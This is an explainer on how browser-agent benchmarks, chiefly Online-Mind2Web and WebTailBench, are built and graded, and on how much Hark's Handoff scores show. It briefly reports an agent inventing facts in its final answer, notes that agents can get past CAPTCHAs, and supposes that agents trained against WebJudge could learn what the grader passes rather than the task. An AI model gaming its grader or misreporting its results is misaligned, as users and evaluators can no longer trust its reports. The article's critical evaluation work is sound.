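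Tokens may be the smallest part of the user's cost. In the example, an errand uses 5 cents' worth of tokens, so a $15 dinner sent to the wrong address costs as much as the tokens for 300 errands. The virtual computer also costs money, and its share of the bill could be noticeable when the tokens cost so little. Hark Pro is free up to a limit, with monthly plans for heavier use, so its customers don't pay by the token. Cheap tokens mainly help Hark offer a generous limit.

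### Speed

Hark also claims that Handoff is faster than its competitors. VentureBeat reported that Hark tested the other companies' models in its own environment and that nobody had independently verified the results. The press coverage gives no times in seconds to support the claim. The only outside observation is still the sandwich order that Wong watched, and he had no competing agent to time it against.

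OpenAI describes its own agents' work as a series of model requests and tool calls. A faster model speeds up only the requests, so an errand can still be slow. If each step takes a browser agent eight seconds and the model accounts for three of them, doubling the model's speed would shorten the errand by about 19%, while halving the number of steps would shorten it by 50%.

Sdan estimated two to five seconds per action for the GPT-5 agent, so 20 actions would take 40 to 100 seconds. Handoff's several minutes look slow by comparison, but Wong didn't count the steps, and DoorDash's pages may have caused much of the delay. A fair test would time several agents on the same errands and websites, from the user's request until only the payment is left to confirm.

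## How Online-Mind2Web tests and grades browser agents

Xue, Qi and colleagues made Online-Mind2Web because they doubted the high scores that browser agents were reporting. In a blog post, they recall that the open-source agent Browser Use had claimed a success rate of 89% by December 2024. OpenAI soon reported a similar figure for its agent Operator. Both figures came from an older benchmark, WebVoyager.

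### Why WebVoyager was too easy

WebVoyager uses live websites, but only 15 of them. Some of its tasks are adapted from an earlier collection called Mind2Web, and a language model wrote others like them. Xue and colleagues found that many of these tasks needed very little navigation. To measure the problem, they built a simple agent that only searched Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager.

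On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent solved 22%. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. A search engine can therefore still answer some of the new benchmark's tasks, which is one reason its rules require agents to start from a named website and not use Google.

WebVoyager's automatic grader was also too lenient. It relies partly on the agent's final answer, which is sometimes made up. When Xue and colleagues asked Browser Use for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, it listed cars that it described as near Kentwood, but one was in Wisconsin and another in California. A grader that relies on the answer can easily pass an attempt like this. Browser Use's 89% came from this grader, so some of the attempts counted as successes may have been failures.

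Other benchmarks avoid live websites. Some use saved pages, where an agent can only follow the path that someone recorded. Others use working copies of websites, which take so much effort to build that few exist. Live websites give a more realistic test, but they keep changing, so the tasks need regular maintenance.

### Choosing and replacing the tasks

Xue and colleagues started with 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, whose tasks came from people recruited online. Of these, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. The researchers removed tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or on websites with strong bot protection. They kept 167 original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark called Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for popular websites. The final 300 tasks cover 136 websites.

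They sorted the tasks by the number of steps a person needed to complete them. In the original version, the levels looked like this:

| Level | Steps for a person | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 5 | 83 | Find the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 143 | Calculate the cost of sending a 3-pound package from New York to Los Angeles by FedEx Ground |
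| Hard | 11 or more | 74 | List used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB, most expensive first |

In Online-Mind2Web, a "hard" task is one that takes many steps. The Mercedes task takes eleven, but each would be easy for someone who has shopped online before. Another task is to solve a puzzle on Chess.com, where the difficulty has little to do with the number of clicks.

The maintainers replace tasks that stop working and try to choose replacements of similar length on the same website. According to the benchmark's dataset page, they updated 36 tasks on November 3, 2025, because the tasks were no longer valid or the website required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. They updated another ten by January 2, 2026, which meant that about 15% of the benchmark had changed in two months.

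This makes old and new scores harder to compare. If none of those 36 tasks was possible in October 2025, an agent tested that month could have scored at most 88%. The actual maximum was probably higher, since some agents can get past a CAPTCHA. Still, part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026 could come from repairs to the test.

### What the tasks leave out

The first 100 tasks on the original list include no instruction to log in, pay or place an order, and neither do the 15 other tasks that Xue and colleagues print in their paper. In most of them, the agent must find a page or produce a filtered list of products. Four of the first 100 end with an item in a shopping cart, such as a pair of noise-cancelling headphones from Amazon for $100 or less. In the task with the most effect on the outside world, the agent must find land for sale in New Mexico and contact the seller with the lowest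 price per acre.

Stopping at the cart is practical because the tests run on live websites, where completing an order would mean buying the item. But this leaves out the steps where a mistake costs the user money, so evidence about completed orders has to come from other tests. Handoff's sandwich order went further than these shopping tasks and reached the payment page.

Removing ambiguous tasks also makes the benchmark easier to grade but less like ordinary life. Adcock's request for a bouquet with "some of the florist's choice" would probably have been removed, since two reviewers could reasonably disagree about which flowers count as correct. The benchmark therefore does little to test whether an agent asks the user a question when it should.

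The exclusion of websites with strong bot protection probably matters more. Among the first 100 tasks, the November 2025 update replaced all four from Macy's, all three from GameStop, and both from Reddit and the property site Redfin. Since it replaced every one of these sites' tasks in that group, the problem was probably the websites rather than the wording of the tasks. A person who wants a shirt from Macy's can't switch to another website as the benchmark did. The success rate measures how well an agent works on websites that let it in, but not how often websites block it.

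### How WebJudge grades an attempt

Grading 300 attempts by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic grader, WebJudge. It uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model reads the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the task states explicitly. For the Mercedes task, these would include the make, the years and the sorting order.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the attempt and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
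3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

The second step is needed because long attempts can produce more screenshots than the model can process at once. Operator's attempts often produced more than 100. Grading only the last screenshot would take less processing, but the grader could miss a filter that the agent set earlier. In the tests on Operator, WebJudge's agreement with people stayed relatively high even for attempts with 80 steps, while two older graders became much less reliable as the attempts got longer.

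WebJudge's instructions are strict about filters. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the attempt fails even though every item shown is cheap enough, since the filter also hides items between $25 and $50. When a task uses a word such as "cheapest", the agent normally has to use the website's sorting function. It doesn't have to filter if the page already shows every available item. A correct search that finds nothing still counts as a success.

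WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, so invented claims like the one about cars near Kentwood can't mislead it. But someone using Handoff to find a baggage allowance will probably read the answer and never look at the page. An agent could open the correct Qatar Airways page, report the wrong weight limit and still pass.

### Comparing WebJudge with people

To check WebJudge, Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the benchmark and had people grade every attempt. At least two reviewers looked at the task, the actions and the screenshots, and a third settled any disagreement. The table compares their grades with WebJudge's when it used OpenAI's o4-mini model:

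| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

On average, WebJudge agreed with human graders on 85.7% of attempts, and the success rates it gave agents differed from the human graders' by 3.8 percentage points. WebVoyager's grading method agreed with human graders 78.7% of the time when it used the same model.

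The 3.8-point gap makes WebJudge look more accurate than it is on individual tasks, because its mistakes partly cancel out. People passed 184 of Operator's 300 attempts and WebJudge passed 175, but they disagreed on about 49. If $F$ is the number of failures that WebJudge wrongly passed and $M$ is the number of successes that it missed, then

$$F + M = 49, \qquad M - F = 184 - 175 = 9$$

By this calculation, WebJudge wrongly passed 20 of Operator's failures and missed 29 of its successes, or about 16% of them. At that rate, an agent that people judged perfect would score only about 84%.

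The gap should therefore grow as agents improve, because WebJudge has fewer failures to pass by mistake. Yutori's agent Navigator fits this pattern. Steel, a company that keeps its own list of scores, lists it at 78.7% when graded by people and 64.7% when graded by WebJudge, a gap of 14 points. WebJudge can help a developer compare two weak versions of an agent, but it can't reliably show which of two nearly perfect agents is better.

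WebJudge was also stricter than people on other benchmarks. Xue and colleagues tested it on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 graded attempts from Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025). WebJudge with o4-mini was right about 82% of the attempts it marked as successes, but it recognized only 47.8% of the real successes. The researchers used more general instructions for this test. The Online-Mind2Web instructions include examples that match its tasks, such as a filter for 2001 to 2012 when the user asked for 2004 to 2012, a mistake that Operator made on the Mercedes task. These examples may have made WebJudge's agreement with people slightly higher on Online-Mind2Web than it would be on new tasks.

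Xue and colleagues suggest that developers could also use WebJudge to reward agents during reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way might learn what WebJudge tends to pass as well as how to complete tasks, so a high WebJudge score would be weaker evidence that it can complete them. Human grading is a useful check on this.

### What the first agents got wrong

The 2025 results showed that the WebVoyager scores were much too high. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents each completed about 30%. Three of those four did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

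Longer tasks were much harder. Across the six agents, the average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. TinyFish, which sells a competing agent, reports in its post *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* that Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and 43% of the hard ones.

The researchers didn't test the agents under equal conditions. To limit costs, they stopped SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps. They allowed Claude 3.7 up to 50 steps but turned off its extended reasoning. Operator, which ran on OpenAI's own remote browser, sometimes took far more than 50 steps. The ranking therefore partly reflects these differences, and some of Operator's lead may come from having more time to explore.

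Filters and sorting caused 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation caused another 19.6%. The remaining errors included skipping a necessary step and misunderstanding the task. Operator had particular trouble with numbers and times. When asked for flights from London to New York arriving between 8 and 11 p.m., it failed to set the time slider correctly. A traveller might miss this kind of error, because a page of flights looks normal even when it shows the wrong hours.

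Operator could also catch its own mistakes. On the clothing site Uniqlo, it selected blue blazers when the task asked for black ones, then corrected the color. The weaker agents tended to type the whole request into a search box and accept the results. Some repeated the same action when they got stuck, and others gave up early.

To compare how directly the agents worked, Xue and colleagues calculated an efficiency score:

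$$E = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{S_i}{\hat{S}_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks the agent completed, $S_i$ is the number of steps it took on task $i$, and $\hat{S}_i$ is the number a person needed. A lower score is better. Operator scored 2.6, so a task that took a person ten steps would typically take Operator about 26. It spent up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks. The other agents scored about 1.0, which means they took roughly as many steps as a person.

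That comparison makes the weaker agents look more efficient than they are, because the formula leaves out failures. An agent that completes only simple tasks and gives up on the rest can get an excellent efficiency score. For Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator, failed attempts took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, and users have to wait through failures too. At Operator's pace, an 11-step task would take about 29 steps, more than the step limit for three of its competitors.

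### Who runs the test now

In the 2025 study, the researchers ran the agents and arranged the grading. For the public leaderboard, each company runs its own agent. Ohio State's natural language processing group maintains the leaderboard and set out the original procedure in its *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*. Under that procedure, a company ran WebJudge on its own results and emailed the group the output, along with the screenshots and actions from every attempt. The group then checked the WebJudge results. If the company had also arranged human grading, the group spot-checked a sample before adding the score.

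On July 1, 2026, about a month before Hark announced Handoff, Careerflow became the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation. At least two trained reviewers grade each attempt independently, and it then goes through a quality check and a final review (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). Companies still have to run their own agents and submit WebJudge results.

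The submitting company pays for the review. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists a price of $3,500 for all 300 attempts and $10 for each later attempt. Part of the fee goes to the Ohio State group. Careerflow tells potential customers that WebJudge is typically 6 to 10% off the true success rate, more than the average gap in the 2025 study. Careerflow has a reason to emphasize WebJudge's weaknesses, but Navigator's 14-point gap suggests it isn't exaggerating.

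Careerflow describes itself as an unbiased third party with no stake in the result. Its listed fee doesn't depend on the score, and using several reviewers should catch many careless mistakes. Still, the companies it grades are also its customers, and it advertises its services with Blink's perfect score. This arrangement is common, as when companies pay their own auditors, but it is less independent than the 2025 study, in which researchers with no agent to sell ran every test themselves.

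The OSU NLP Group's three main rules for submissions are that agents must start from the website named in the task, the action record must leave out the agent's own claims about what it achieved, and companies must use o4-mini for WebJudge. The group also asks developers not to train their agents on the benchmark, but it cannot easily enforce this, and WebGym's training tasks already draw on the benchmark.

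The leaderboard's published rules don't limit repeated attempts, and they don't tell companies which attempt to submit if they run a task several times. This could make a large difference. If an agent completes a task with probability $s$ and the company keeps the best of $k$ independent attempts, the chance of submitting a success is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

A person ordering dinner needs an agent's first attempt to work, but a test that allows three attempts per task would count a success on any of them. If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score 99.2%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

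Careerflow's account of its work for Blink, which began before the official partnership, shows how an agent can get a second attempt at a task. On one task, the agent had found the right chart, but the chart was just below the visible part of the page, so the reviewers marked the task for another run. On another, the agent used a list of top buys for 2026 when the user had asked for 2025. A reviewer flagged the mistake for the team to decide on, but Careerflow doesn't report what the team decided. Rerunning a task because of a badly placed screenshot is reasonable, but rerunning it because the agent used the wrong year would give the agent another try at a task it had failed.

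Outsiders could check for such decisions if they had the full record of every attempt. TinyFish published all 300 of its runs, and the Ohio State group has released human grades for individual tasks, including a set from November 2025 in OSU NLP Group's *Online_Mind2Web_Leaderboard*. Careerflow promises its customers confidentiality, so each company decides whether to publish its attempts and disclose how many times it ran each task.

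## What Handoff's 97.67% score shows

Handoff's entry on the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard carries the date August 4, 2026, the day before Hark announced the product. Human reviewers passed all of its attempts at the easy and hard tasks and 95.04% of its attempts at the medium ones. Its closest competitor there is Navigator n1.5, a model from Yutori that can click like a person or run code inside the page. Careerflow lists these results for the two agents, and the last column converts them into tasks:

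| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 100% | 95.04% | 100% | 97.67% | 7 |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 8 |

OpenAI's Operator, the best agent in the 2025 study, failed 116 of the 300 tasks. Repairs to the test may explain a little of the improvement since then, but not most of it. Handoff is evidently very good at finding pages and setting filters on websites that don't block it, which is mainly what the benchmark covers.

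### Seven failures, all on medium tasks

Out of 300 tasks, Handoff's 97.67% means seven failures and Navigator's 97.33% means eight. The number of tasks at each difficulty level is an inference. If all seven of Handoff's failures were on medium tasks, its score of 95.04% on those tasks means there were 141 of them. Navigator's results would then fit five failures on medium tasks and three on hard ones, in a benchmark with 83 easy, 141 medium and 76 hard tasks. They would fit equally well with 82 easy and 77 hard tasks. Grades for each task would settle these counts, but the ones that OSU NLP Group had released by early 2026 stop at November 2025, before either agent was tested.

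Unlike agents in 2025, which did much worse on tasks with more steps, Handoff completed every task in the longest group and failed seven medium ones. If its failures were spread at random over the 300 tasks, all seven would be medium tasks only about once in 200 runs. The number of steps therefore probably didn't make these seven difficult. The cause could be a website that loads badly or a request that the reviewers read more strictly than the agent did.

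The perfect score on hard tasks also does not rule out failures on long errands. It covers only 76 tasks, so it is compatible with a true success rate of about 95%.

### A lead of one task

If Hark ran the test again, or used 300 similar tasks, Handoff would probably get a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which works better than simpler formulas for rates close to 100%, calculates it as

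$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of tasks completed, $n$ is the number of tasks and $z$ is 1.96. The interval is 95.3% to 98.9% for Handoff and 94.8% to 98.6% for Navigator.

The two ranges are nearly the same, so the results don't show which agent is better. If both agents had a true success rate of 97.5% on such tasks, then in about nine out of ten comparisons their scores would still differ by at least one task, and either agent could score higher.

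Comparing the agents task by task doesn't show which is better either. If both had the same tasks, Handoff completed the three hard ones that Navigator failed, and Navigator completed at least two medium ones that Handoff failed. Three tasks to two is too small a difference to pick a winner, and so is eight to seven, which would be the count if the agents had no failures in common.

A benchmark would have to be much larger, with roughly 34,000 tasks for each agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 97.33% and 97.67%. The agents differ more clearly in price. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) gives prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, compared with Handoff's $0.18 and $2.37.

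### Grading errors and changed tasks

The confidence intervals don't account for grading mistakes, and a single changed grade could turn Handoff's lead into a tie. Navigator's score has already risen by eight or nine tasks, from the 94.5% Yutori first measured to the 97.3% the outside reviewers gave it. If the reviewers graded the same attempts as Yutori, they disagreed with Yutori on about that many tasks. But if Yutori had run the agent again in the meantime, luck and changes to the websites could explain part of the increase.

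The outside review was thorough. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators made a final check after Careerflow's usual reviews. Kohli promises that Careerflow treats every submission the same way, so Handoff's attempts should have had similar scrutiny. This makes careless mistakes unlikely, but even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a page satisfies a vague request.

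Different graders scored the older entries. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports that human graders from the company Halluminate gave the first version of Navigator 78.7%. Some of the 18.6-point improvement between the two versions could come from the change of graders, but an improvement that large must mostly reflect a better agent.

The tasks may also have changed between Navigator's verified result in June and Handoff's in August. A shop can remove a filter or start blocking visitors from data centres, and the maintainers may not find out until an agent fails. The first Navigator's results from November 2025 fit a benchmark with 81 easy, 143 medium and 76 hard tasks, which differs slightly from the split that fits Handoff's results. Navigator failed eight tasks, one more than Handoff, so a single broken task that the maintainers fixed between the two runs could account for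 the difference.

### Who ran the test and who graded it

Some press reports describe Handoff's benchmark score as independently validated, while VentureBeat reported that nobody had independently verified Hark's results. Which account is right depends on which part of the test is being discussed.

As with every entry on the leaderboard, the company ran its own agent and outside reviewers graded the attempts. Their grades are good evidence that the submitted attempts completed the tasks. But the reviewers couldn't tell from one attempt per task whether Hark had made others, or whether customers would get the same model and harness.

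Extra attempts can make a large difference to a success rate. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, a customer reports that the model succeeded on 95% of about 30,000 homeowners' association and property tax websites at the first attempt, and on all of them within three. Nothing published suggests that Hark picked the best of several attempts. An outside group could rule out this possibility by running Handoff once on each task, preferably through an ordinary customer account.

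### Blink's perfect score

Hark called its result the "top-ever score" on the benchmark, which is wrong if an earlier result from the agent Blink counts. On February 5, 2026, Jain announced that Blink was the first agent to complete every task.

Blink's case is fairly strong. Its human graders came from Careerflow, which became the benchmark's official grader in July, and they followed much the same process Careerflow now uses for the leaderboard.

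In Hark's favor, Blink is missing from Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard, where a perfect score would have put it first. Neither company gives a reason in its account of the result. Blink may never have submitted its attempts, since a listing also requires WebJudge results and Careerflow reviewed Blink before the official partnership began. The benchmark's creators made the final check on Navigator's result, but Careerflow doesn't say they checked Blink's. Careerflow is also careful to write that Blink "reports" a perfect score.

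A perfect score is also very hard to get in one run. An agent with a true success rate of 97.67% would complete 300 tasks in a row less than once in 1,000 tries. It would need a success rate of about 99.77% to have an even chance of completing all 300.

Repeated attempts make a perfect score much easier to reach. If the 97.67% agent could retry each failed task once, and second attempts succeeded as often as first ones, it would have about an 85% chance of a perfect score, although real retries would help less. Careerflow's reviewers marked at least one of Blink's tasks for another run, but Careerflow doesn't say how many tasks Blink reran, so Blink's 100% isn't clearly comparable with a score from first attempts. Hark hasn't shown that its own score comes only from first attempts either.

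Hark could accurately have claimed the highest score on the official leaderboard. Instead it claimed a "top-ever" score, although a competitor had already announced a higher one, with human grading by the same company. Someone would have to run both agents on the same tasks under the same rules to find out whether Blink is better.

### The competitors in Hark's chart

Hark's chart compares Handoff with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The scores come from three separate tests:

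| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Who graded it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI | Not disclosed | By March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase | Browserbase's own automatic grader | By July 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | Probably Google DeepMind | People | By autumn 2025 |

Enterprise DNA (2026) and VentureBeat say the OpenAI model in the chart is GPT-5.4, while others say it is GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 is correct, because OpenAI published the 92.8% score when it released that model. GPT-5.4 reached that score using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

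OpenAI's figure can't come from a single run of all 300 tasks, because 278 successes would give 92.7% and 279 would give 93.0%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or left out some tasks.

#### Claude

Claude's 84% on the benchmark comes from a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), not from Anthropic itself. Vellum, an AI company, identifies the customer as Miguel Gonzalez of Browserbase, and a Yutori footnote says Browserbase used a custom automatic grader. The harness was probably Stagehand, Browserbase's open-source framework, which supports the benchmark according to Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents*.

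Gonzalez also called the result a meaningful jump over GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 must have scored below 84% in Browserbase's test, although the older GPT-5.4 had scored 92.8% in OpenAI's test. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be that much worse at browsing. Browserbase's test was probably harder or its grader stricter, so the chart doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better than Claude Opus 4.8, or how far either is behind Handoff.

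Automatic grading alone could account for much of the gap. At WebJudge's error rate on Operator, a perfect agent would score only about 84%. Browserbase's grader may make fewer mistakes, but people graded Handoff, and comparing human grades with a program's can easily favor Hark.

The results for an older Claude model show how much scores depend on the whole setup. Steel lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.53% with a harness called Agent Browser Protocol. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports 65.8% for the same model in a comparison with a different grader, GPT-6 Luna. The 25-point difference is about five times Handoff's 4.9-point lead over GPT-5.4.

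#### Gemini

VentureBeat calls the Google model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The matching leaderboard entry is Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and Yutori uses both names for the same 69.0%. Steel attributes the figure to Yutori, which published comparisons in November 2025. But the OSU NLP Group had already added grades for Google's agent in a file dated September 29, and its results at each difficulty level fit the original split of 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks. So the test probably took place before the big update on November 3, and Yutori may have only repeated the result.

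The harness behind the 69.0% score is less certain. Browserbase helped Google DeepMind evaluate this model with Stagehand, but Steel lists that combination at 65.0%, so the higher score may come from another setup.

Hark's chart shows Handoff ahead of an old Google model. The Gemini result was about ten months old when Hark announced Handoff, and Yutori was already comparing Navigator with Gemini 3 Flash on other tests in May.

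#### ACT-2

ACT-2, an agent from the company Enhans, also runs on GPT-5.4, and its reported leaderboard score of about 92.7% is easy to confuse with OpenAI's own result. Careerflow's page instead lists ACT-2 at 57.3%, with 81.9% on easy tasks, 54.5% on medium and 35.1% on hard.

Those numbers are almost certainly a mistake. Steel lists the same four numbers for ACT-1, an Enhans agent from August 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Careerflow also ranks ACT-2 third, above agents with 78.7% and 69.0%, which fits a score of 92.7% rather than 57.3%.

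ACT-2 scored 92.7%, failing 22 tasks, 15 more than Handoff. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If people graded ACT-2 under the same rules, this comparison is better evidence than Hark's chart that Handoff can beat an agent built on an OpenAI model. However, it compares whole systems, so the difference could come from the harness as much as from the model.

### The leaderboard by December 2026

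Handoff was still first on Careerflow's page in late November, ahead of Navigator n1.5, ACT-2, the first Navigator and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI and Anthropic had no entries of their own in the top five, and Google's was more than a year old. Handoff therefore had the best result among the agents that companies had chosen to submit, but many of the strongest models were missing.

A separate leaderboard, HAL at Princeton, has a best score of only 42.33% on the same benchmark. This doesn't contradict Hark's result, because HAL has stopped adding new models and its newest is GPT-5, from August 2025. HAL also tests models in standard harnesses, which can lower their scores. GPT-5 scored 42.33% in one and 32.00% in another.

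When Navigator n1.5 reached 97.3%, Yutori declared the benchmark effectively saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. This is true of the best agents. Browser Use had also reported 97.0% by April, although with a grader it built itself.

A new agent can beat Handoff by at most seven tasks. Only a perfect score would be a statistically significant improvement under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two success rates.

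The benchmark's maintainers promise on its dataset page to revise simple tasks once agents' scores saturate. That may not be enough, since Handoff also completed every hard task. Adding steps might not make the benchmark difficult again either, because Handoff failed only on tasks of medium length. Tasks that require logging in, paying or asking the user a question would test abilities that the benchmark mostly leaves out.

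Yutori has already started using a different test. *Navigator n2* (2026), published on August 26, reports that the company's next model got a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers whole desktop computers. That leaves much more room for improvement.

Online-Mind2Web can still separate weaker agents. On December 2, the research institute Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of browser agents that developers can download and adapt (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*). With GPT-6 Luna as the grader, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 75.3% and the 4-billion-parameter version 60.3%, according to Le Fil IA. The difference of about 45 tasks is large enough for a developer to conclude that the bigger model is better at this kind of browsing.

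## Results on WebTailBench and Hark's own test

In the press release for Handoff, Hark called it the world's best web-browsing agent and cited only its result on Online-Mind2Web. The company also published results from two other tests. Handoff came second on one of them, a Microsoft benchmark called WebTailBench, and first on the other, which Hark made itself:

| Model | WebTailBench v2 | Hark's internal test |
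|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 68.6 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.9 | 80.5 |

GPT-5.5 beats Claude by 5.4 points on WebTailBench but loses to it by 5.3 points on Hark's test. The ranking of these models therefore depends heavily on the tasks and the grading. Hark had no reason to understate its own agent's score, so GPT-5.5's lead on WebTailBench is easier to believe than Handoff's lead on the internal test.

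### What WebTailBench asks agents to do

Microsoft researchers introduced WebTailBench with their Fara-7B agent in November 2025 because they thought existing tests had too few of the errands people want done. *Fara-7B* points out that Online-Mind2Web had only three tasks about flights, and that about a quarter of its instructions asked the agent only to browse, find or view something.

WebTailBench has 609 tasks on live websites, including 51 about flights. Eight of its eleven categories each test one skill: shopping, flights, hotels, restaurants, activities, event tickets, real estate or job applications. One restaurant task is to get an outdoor table in Tallahassee between 5:30 and 8 p.m. on any of the next three weekends, with a note about a peanut allergy. The other three categories are shopping lists, price comparisons and tasks that combine several pieces of research. One of these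 tasks is to find Dario Amodei's prediction of future unemployment and how far it exceeds the highest US rate in 2001.

These errands take more actions than those on WebVoyager, the older benchmark. Fara-7B averaged 41 actions, compared with 16.5 on WebVoyager, and an agent built on GPT-5 averaged 30, compared with 17.

### Grading and the later versions

In the original version, language models graded each attempt. They checked whether the result fitted the request, whether the screenshots supported the agent's answer, and whether the agent had earned at least 80% of the points on a checklist written for the task. This method agreed with people 83.3% of the time. An agent that properly reported that a hotel was sold out got full credit.

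The grader also had a serious flaw. It marked agents down for stopping at a page that asked for customer details, even when they would have had to invent a name and address to continue. In version 1.5, Awadallah and colleagues changed the grader to accept a stop at that point. They also updated 270 tasks that had old dates or unclear wording and began reporting two scores for each agent.

The new grader came from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It calculates a process score from the checklist:

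$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e_i}{\sum_{i \in A} m_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of requirements that apply, $e_i$ is the points the agent earned for requirement $i$, and $m_i$ is the maximum. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only one of those requirements counts. WebTailBench counts a score of at least 0.8 as a process success. An outcome success requires that a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. One that adds an unwanted warranty loses some process points and almost always fails on outcome.

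Hark used version 2 of WebTailBench, and it is unclear what Microsoft changed in that version. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes it as 609 tasks that a language model grades against task-specific checklists, so the size and general method apparently did not change.

It is also unclear whether Hark's figures are process or outcome scores. In Microsoft's test on version 1.5 of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% for process and 57.4% for outcome. GPT-5.5's 72.3 would be a big improvement on GPT-5.4 if it is an outcome score, but a decline if it is a process score. It is therefore more likely to be an outcome score, although Hark used a newer version of the benchmark and probably a different harness.

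At least two of the scores can't come from a single pass-or-fail run of all 609 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-5.5's 72.3% falls between the scores for 440 successes (72.2%) and 441 (72.4%), and no whole number of successes gives Claude's 66.9% either. Hark may have averaged several runs, left out some tasks or given partial credit.

The gaps between the models are small, too. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

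$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If each model had one attempt at each of 609 tasks, the standard error of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Handoff would be 2.6 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way, more than GPT-5.5's 3.7-point lead over Handoff and much more than Handoff's 1.7-point lead over Claude. Since the models presumably had the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. Without one, WebTailBench shows three agents of roughly similar ability.

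### Hark's internal test

Outsiders know little about Hark's internal test beyond the three scores. They can't run it, and VentureBeat reported that Hark tested the competing models in its own environment.

An internal test can still be useful. Other companies can't train on its tasks if Hark keeps them private, and Hark can choose errands that resemble what its customers request, perhaps including some that require an account. But Hark's engineers can also see which tasks Handoff fails and work on those before the next run. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this, so some of Handoff's lead could come from Hark's familiarity with the test.

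By the same calculation as above, Hark's test would need nearly 1,600 tasks for Handoff's 2.7-point lead over Claude to exceed the margin of error, and about 200 for its 8-point lead over GPT-5.5. A test of ordinary size could therefore show that Handoff does better than GPT-5.5 on Hark's chosen tasks in Hark's environment, but probably not that it does better than Claude.

### How the harness changes a score

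Koh and colleagues measured how a harness affects results on WebTailBench v2. In the ordinary setup, a single Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 20.8% of the tasks. In the other, a manager split each task into parts, sent up to four agents to work on them at once, and revised the plan as they reported back. Success rose to 23.8% with Qwen as both manager and workers, and to 29.5% when the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Qwen as manager.

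The 3-point gain from the harness alone is nearly as large as GPT-5.5's lead over Handoff. The harness also increased the median task time from 39 minutes with a single agent to 61 minutes with the Qwen manager.

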